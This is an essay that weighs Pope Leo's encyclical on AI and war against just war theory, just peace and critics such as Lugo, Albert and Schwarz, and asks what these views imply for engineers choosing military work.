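Just war theory already allows for the first and third points through proportionality and last resort. There is good reason to think that a nuclear war could never meet the criteria, but that conclusion relies on the criteria themselves. The second point is more serious, because a theory could be correct and still do harm if governments mostly use it as an excuse.

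Leo is more definite about AI. He wants "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on both developing and using it for war, partly to avoid an arms race. He argues that autonomous weapons are becoming so easy to deploy that war seems more "feasible", which he thinks violates the principle of last resort. Pfaff has the same worry about technology that distances soldiers from violence, and low cost adds to this worry. Catholic Moral Theology (2026) cites old Pentagon estimates that a soldier in Afghanistan cost $850,000 a year, while an armed TALON robot cost less than $230,000.

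Leo also forbids leaving lethal or irreversible decisions to artificial systems. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's department for human development, explained Leo's criteria in Sofia on 17 November 2026, and InfoVaticana's *Czerny, al presentar «Magnifica humanitas» en Bulgaria* (2026) reports three. First, it must be possible to identify everyone responsible, from the people who design and train a system to those who authorize and use it. Second, whoever decides to use lethal force must have time to judge. Third, armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants and protect the infrastructure that civilians need to survive.

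The demand for time has the clearest consequences for a designer. An officer who receives 200 proposed targets an hour has 18 seconds for each, but would have three minutes if the designer limited the system to 20 an hour. Armies may well ask for the faster version. The security scholar Craig Albert, a Catholic, cites reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine aims for a faster tempo and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An engineer who accepts Leo's criteria should refuse to remove the limit.

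The warning about an arms race also applies to investors. A fund that backs a weapons company because it promises to be first, as Stephens and Boyle recommend, helps pay for the race.

### Outdated or obsolete?

Early readers disagreed about how much of just war theory Leo had rejected. According to Aleteia's *The pope says just war theory is over* (2026), no earlier pope had stated so plainly that the theory was outdated. The headline of The Irish Times' *Pope Leo is right* (2026) attributes to him the view that there is no such thing as a just war, but the encyclical contains no such statement.

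In *¿Desactualizada u obsoleta?*, Lugo (2026) distinguishes outdated theories from obsolete ones and argues that an outdated theory should be updated rather than discarded. Lugo and Winright both point out that Leo himself uses just war criteria. Leo appeals to last resort, proportionality and the protection of noncombatants, and Lugo thinks Leo's condemnation of militias and criminal networks assumes the criterion of legitimate authority.

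They are right that Leo is not a pacifist. But someone can use several of the criteria and still reject the traditional view of what counts as a just cause. The most natural reading is that Leo keeps the conditions on how to fight and the requirement of last resort, but narrows just cause to self-defence. Czerny, who prefers to speak of just defence, seems to read him this way. He said in Sofia that Leo considers just war theory superseded. The Vatican has not settled the matter, though. Earlier in November Cardinal Gallagher, who handles its relations with other states, defended the just war doctrine against what he called a dangerous pacifism.

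Updating the theory could also make it more permissive. Lugo asks whether a state that attacks others through proxies is committing aggression, and what this implies for using force preventively against it. The question is fair because an armed group with a foreign sponsor can kill as many people as an army. But in a footnote to paragraph 192, Leo quotes Pope Francis's warning that people interpret the right of defence too broadly and so wrongly justify "preventive" attacks. An engineer whose government bombs the sponsors of militias could call the war defensive under Lugo's suggestion, but probably not under Leo's view.

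In *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) disagrees with Leo more openly. He argues that the technology that helps people negotiate also helps aggressors attack, so wars will continue and democracies must be ready to fight them with as little harm as possible. He agrees that machines should not make lethal decisions, but he wants armies to keep developing AI that helps humans make them. He admits that there isn't enough evidence that such AI reduces civilian deaths, and that the wars in Gaza and Iran support Leo's fears. His case therefore depends on the claim that pausing would be riskier than continuing. He argues that a pause would give less scrupulous states an advantage, but he doesn't show how large it would be.

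### What changes if only self-defence remains

If narrow self-defence is the only just cause for war that remains, soldiers lose more of their permissions than weapons makers do. Suppose a country may fight only when someone attacks its own territory, and no longer to defend an ally or stop an atrocity. German troops then could not fight in Ukraine, but a German engineer could still make missiles for Ukrainians, because the Ukrainians firing them would be defending their own territory.

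The rule would matter more to engineers whose government fights abroad. The war in Afghanistan is the only large war the United States has fought since 1945 that began as a response to an attack on American territory. An engineer who made bombs for the American air force in 1991 was helping to free Kuwait, whose own army had already lost. That work would be wrong under the narrow rule, which seems a good reason to doubt the rule.

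Earlier popes interpreted defence more broadly. In 2000 John Paul II wrote that when an aggressor threatens to overwhelm civilians and other measures have failed, it is legitimate and even obligatory to "disarm the aggressor". Francis said in 2014 that stopping an unjust aggressor was permissible, though he would not say that this meant bombing. If Leo accepts this much, the liberation of Kuwait may still count as defence, and the main change is that governments must meet a stricter standard of evidence.

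A strict rule would help an engineer more if the government applied it to its weapons and not just to its wars. For decades Japan allowed itself only the minimum force needed for self-defence, and its government declared that it could not own intercontinental missiles, long-range bombers or attack carriers. An engineer joining a Japanese arms company in 1990 could therefore be fairly sure that they would never have to work on these. But even this rule proved flexible. In 2022 Japan decided it needed the ability to strike bases in an enemy's territory, and in 2024 it agreed to buy 400 American Tomahawk cruise missiles. The government still describes its policy as exclusively defensive. It may be right, given how many missiles North Korea and China have, but an engineer who relied on the word "defence" in 1990 would not have expected it to include buying these missiles.

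### When both sides cite the criteria

Some critics think the criteria are so vague that anyone can cite them. Winright has read more than a hundred articles and interviews that used them to attack or defend the war with Iran. People also disputed who understood the criteria. According to National Catholic Reporter's *In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church's needle on slavery, just war*, Vice President Vance publicly questioned the Pope's grasp of his own church's teaching.

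A government can cite a just war criterion without meeting it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin claimed to be acting in self-defence and accused Ukraine of genocide against Russian speakers. Within weeks the International Court of Justice said it had seen no evidence of genocide, and 141 states voted at the United Nations to condemn the invasion. Both sides had appealed to similar principles, and those principles still supported one side over the other. Leo's alternative is open to the same misuse, since Putin's excuse was self-defence.

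People who cite the same criteria often disagree about facts. McElroy and Johnson disagreed about whether an Iranian attack was imminent, and no theory of war could have settled that. Vague criteria are a bigger problem when people agree on the facts but still disagree about proportionality. Two honest people can accept the same forecast of 5,000 deaths and differ over whether regaining a province is worth it, and just war theory doesn't specify how many deaths would be too many.

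Engineers can sometimes avoid these disputes by choosing work that is acceptable under several interpretations, such as making interceptors during the Iran war. If no such work is available, they have to make a judgment that reasonable people will dispute, as doctors and judges often must.

### Judges with something to gain

Even clear criteria would not help much if the people applying them wanted a particular answer. Governments judge their own wars, companies judge their own contracts, and engineers judge the work they are paid to do. Elke Schwarz told Computer Weekly that calls for caution about military AI are "increasingly drowned out" by companies selling products and by policymakers who are "enthralled" with them.

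A simple calculation shows how little an interested party's word is worth. By Bayes' rule, when someone makes a claim about a war,

new odds that the war is just = old odds × *a* ÷ *b*

where *a* is how often that speaker makes the claim about just wars, and *b* how often about unjust ones. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that a war is just, which is odds of 3 to 7. If the government calls all its just wars just, and 95% of its unjust ones, hearing it do so raises the chance only to 31%. Now suppose that employees who would lose their bonuses by objecting still object to 40% of the unjust wars and 5% of the just ones. If they object to this war, the chance that it is just falls to about 5%.

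So the engineer should listen more to people who have something to lose by what they say. This applies to critics of the industry too, since a professor who condemns arms companies usually risks nothing by it and may please colleagues.

Engineers can also guard against self-interest. Before looking at a job offer, they can write down which customers and weapons they would refuse. They can ask whether the company's ethics board has ever rejected a profitable contract, because a board that has approved everything may not be applying a standard. Albert wants Congress to fund military AI programmes only if the Pentagon reports that it meets requirements for human control, testing and accountability. This would help, but the Pentagon would be reporting on itself, so someone outside it should check its reports.

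Biased use of a standard is a reason to find better judges, but it does not show that the standard is wrong. A firm that checks its own accounts has a conflict of interest, which is a reason to bring in an outside auditor rather than to give up accounting. However, war has very few independent judges. Courts such as the one that dealt with Putin's claim can rarely enforce their rulings, and no one independently reviews an engineer's choice of employer.

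### When ethics becomes compliance

Schwarz makes a different complaint in *Ethics & International Affairs*. Scholars have written about military AI for at least a decade, but she thinks they keep returning to how to build responsibility into a design or translate it into policy. Most of this discussion concerns compliance with international humanitarian law and other legal requirements. An act can be lawful and still be unethical, so she fears that an elastic term like "responsible AI" will strip ethical thinking about war of its substance. In an earlier essay, *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), she argued that ethics had "taken a leave of absence" from armed forces that rely heavily on AI.

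She criticises responsible AI, but just war theory is open to the same objection. The in bello conditions closely resemble the law, so a company that consults only those conditions may end up treating its lawyers' advice as an ethical judgment. Albert, for example, asks for five enforceable guardrails: meaningful human control, auditing and accountability, rigorous testing, legal review and democratic oversight. All five are worth having, but a targeting system could satisfy them and still help a country conquer its neighbour, as could a weapon that passes an Article 36 review.

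The ad bellum conditions are the part of just war theory that a compliance office is most likely to leave out, and applying them would reveal the problem in this example. So the theory remedies some of what Schwarz objects to, if companies use all of it. It won't help if they treat just cause as a formality and accept whatever reason the customer gives.

Record-keeping carries a similar risk. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 essay on military AI, warns that tracing a decision to someone is not the same as holding that person accountable. Suppose a log records that an engineer set a classification threshold at 0.6 on 3 March. Investigators can then find the engineer, which meets part of Leo's demand that responsible people be identifiable. But the log does not show whether the engineer thought about who lived in the town, and it does not make anyone answer for the result.

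Schwarz traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return, and takes it to mean answering to the people an action affects, as humans and not as data points. An engineer could apply this by imagining having to explain the threshold to someone whose brother the system had wrongly marked. This is useful because "it met the contract" would sound inadequate. But the engineer would still need to know what an adequate answer was, and that is hard to work out without the criteria of proportionality and necessity.

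### Does misuse presuppose the standard?

Defenders of just war theory reply that misuse does not invalidate it. Winright quotes the Jesuit theologian John Courtney Murray, who said of violations in the Second World War that the Ten Commandments do not lose their force because people break them. A critic who says that a government has misused the theory must have some idea of its proper use. Commenting on the Iran war in The Patriot Post (2026), Robert Maginnis writes that without the theory "there is no vocabulary left with which to hold a government accountable".

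Maginnis exaggerates, since pacifists condemned wars long before anyone wrote a list of six criteria, and lawyers can accuse a government of aggression without mentioning Augustine. But Murray's logic is sound, though limited. If Leo thinks governments have defended wars that were not justified, he needs some standard for judging those wars unjustified.

Murray's comparison overlooks that "You shall not kill" only prohibits, while just war theory also permits some wars. A murderer has no use for the commandment, but a government planning an invasion wants the permission that the theory can grant. The right of self-defence in criminal law is a better comparison, because killers often claim it falsely. People keep that right anyway, partly because a court can examine the claim before acquitting anyone. A government usually goes to war without facing such a court, which is why misuse is a bigger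 problem for just war theory than for the Ten Commandments.

The reply also leaves open whether the theory prevents unjust wars. Maginnis takes the public debate about Iran as proof that the theory works as a moral check, but the debate did not stop the war. The debate might have made later wars less likely or persuaded some people to refuse to take part, though it might equally have reassured others that serious people had found a justification. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, so Leo could accept everything Murray says and still think the church should stop teaching the theory.

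This objection matters less for an individual engineer, because a theory that fails to restrain presidents can still help one person decide whether to accept a job. The theory also does not always excuse military work. The January 2026 post on Catholic Moral Theology, published before the encyclical and the attack on Iran, relied partly on the just war tradition to ask whether Catholics could take part in the American military-industrial complex "at any level". Ruling out all participation would hardly be permissive, but I think it would go too far, because it would rule out making body armour or interceptors that protect an ally's cities.

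### Just peace

The main alternative to just war theory in Catholic discussion is just peace, a family of approaches that start with how to prevent conflicts and repair their damage, rather than when to fight. In 2016 a conference in Rome, organized by a Vatican department and the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi, asked the church to stop teaching just war theory and adopt such an approach. The Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) links Leo's call to disarm AI with building a just peace. McElroy, in *With Pope Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition*, welcomes the church's progress in moving peacebuilding and nonviolence to the centre, but he judged his own country's war with Iran by the traditional just war criteria.

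Just peace gives engineers some guidance that just war theory lacks. Engineers can use just war criteria to judge whether a job is permissible, but not whether another job would be better. Someone who takes peacebuilding seriously might design machines for clearing mines, or sensors for detecting secret nuclear tests. The global network that monitors nuclear tests has recorded every one North Korea has announced since 2006. Like missile companies, it needs people who understand signal processing. A graduate with offers from both may find it more useful to ask which job does more for peace than whether the missile job is permissible.

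Just peacemaking offers less help in choosing between weapons. The Christian ethicist Glen Stassen and his colleagues drew up ten practices of just peacemaking in the 1990s, and the one closest to an engineer's work is to reduce offensive weapons and the arms trade. An engineer could cite it as a reason to turn down an arms exporter. But Ukraine has needed tanks to retake its own towns, so someone still has to decide which exports are justified and explain why.

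Schwarz's question, whether present work is likely to push the world into a more violent future, has a similar limitation. If Ukraine had surrendered in February 2022, there would have been less fighting that spring, so someone who counted only violence might have refused to send it missiles. Explaining why sending them was right requires distinguishing the violence of an invasion from the violence of resisting it.

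Winright therefore proposes combining the two approaches in "integral paxology", from a word for the study of peace. Nonviolence is the starting point, and the just war criteria govern any force that remains. The theologian Anna Rowlands, who took part in the Vatican presentation, similarly reads Leo as placing just war theory among wider criteria for building peace. A radar engineer applying the combined approach could first look for work that prevents wars, such as monitoring a ceasefire. If the only offers come from a company making interceptors for Kharkiv and another making bombers for a government that threatens its neighbours, the engineer would need the just war criteria to distinguish between them.
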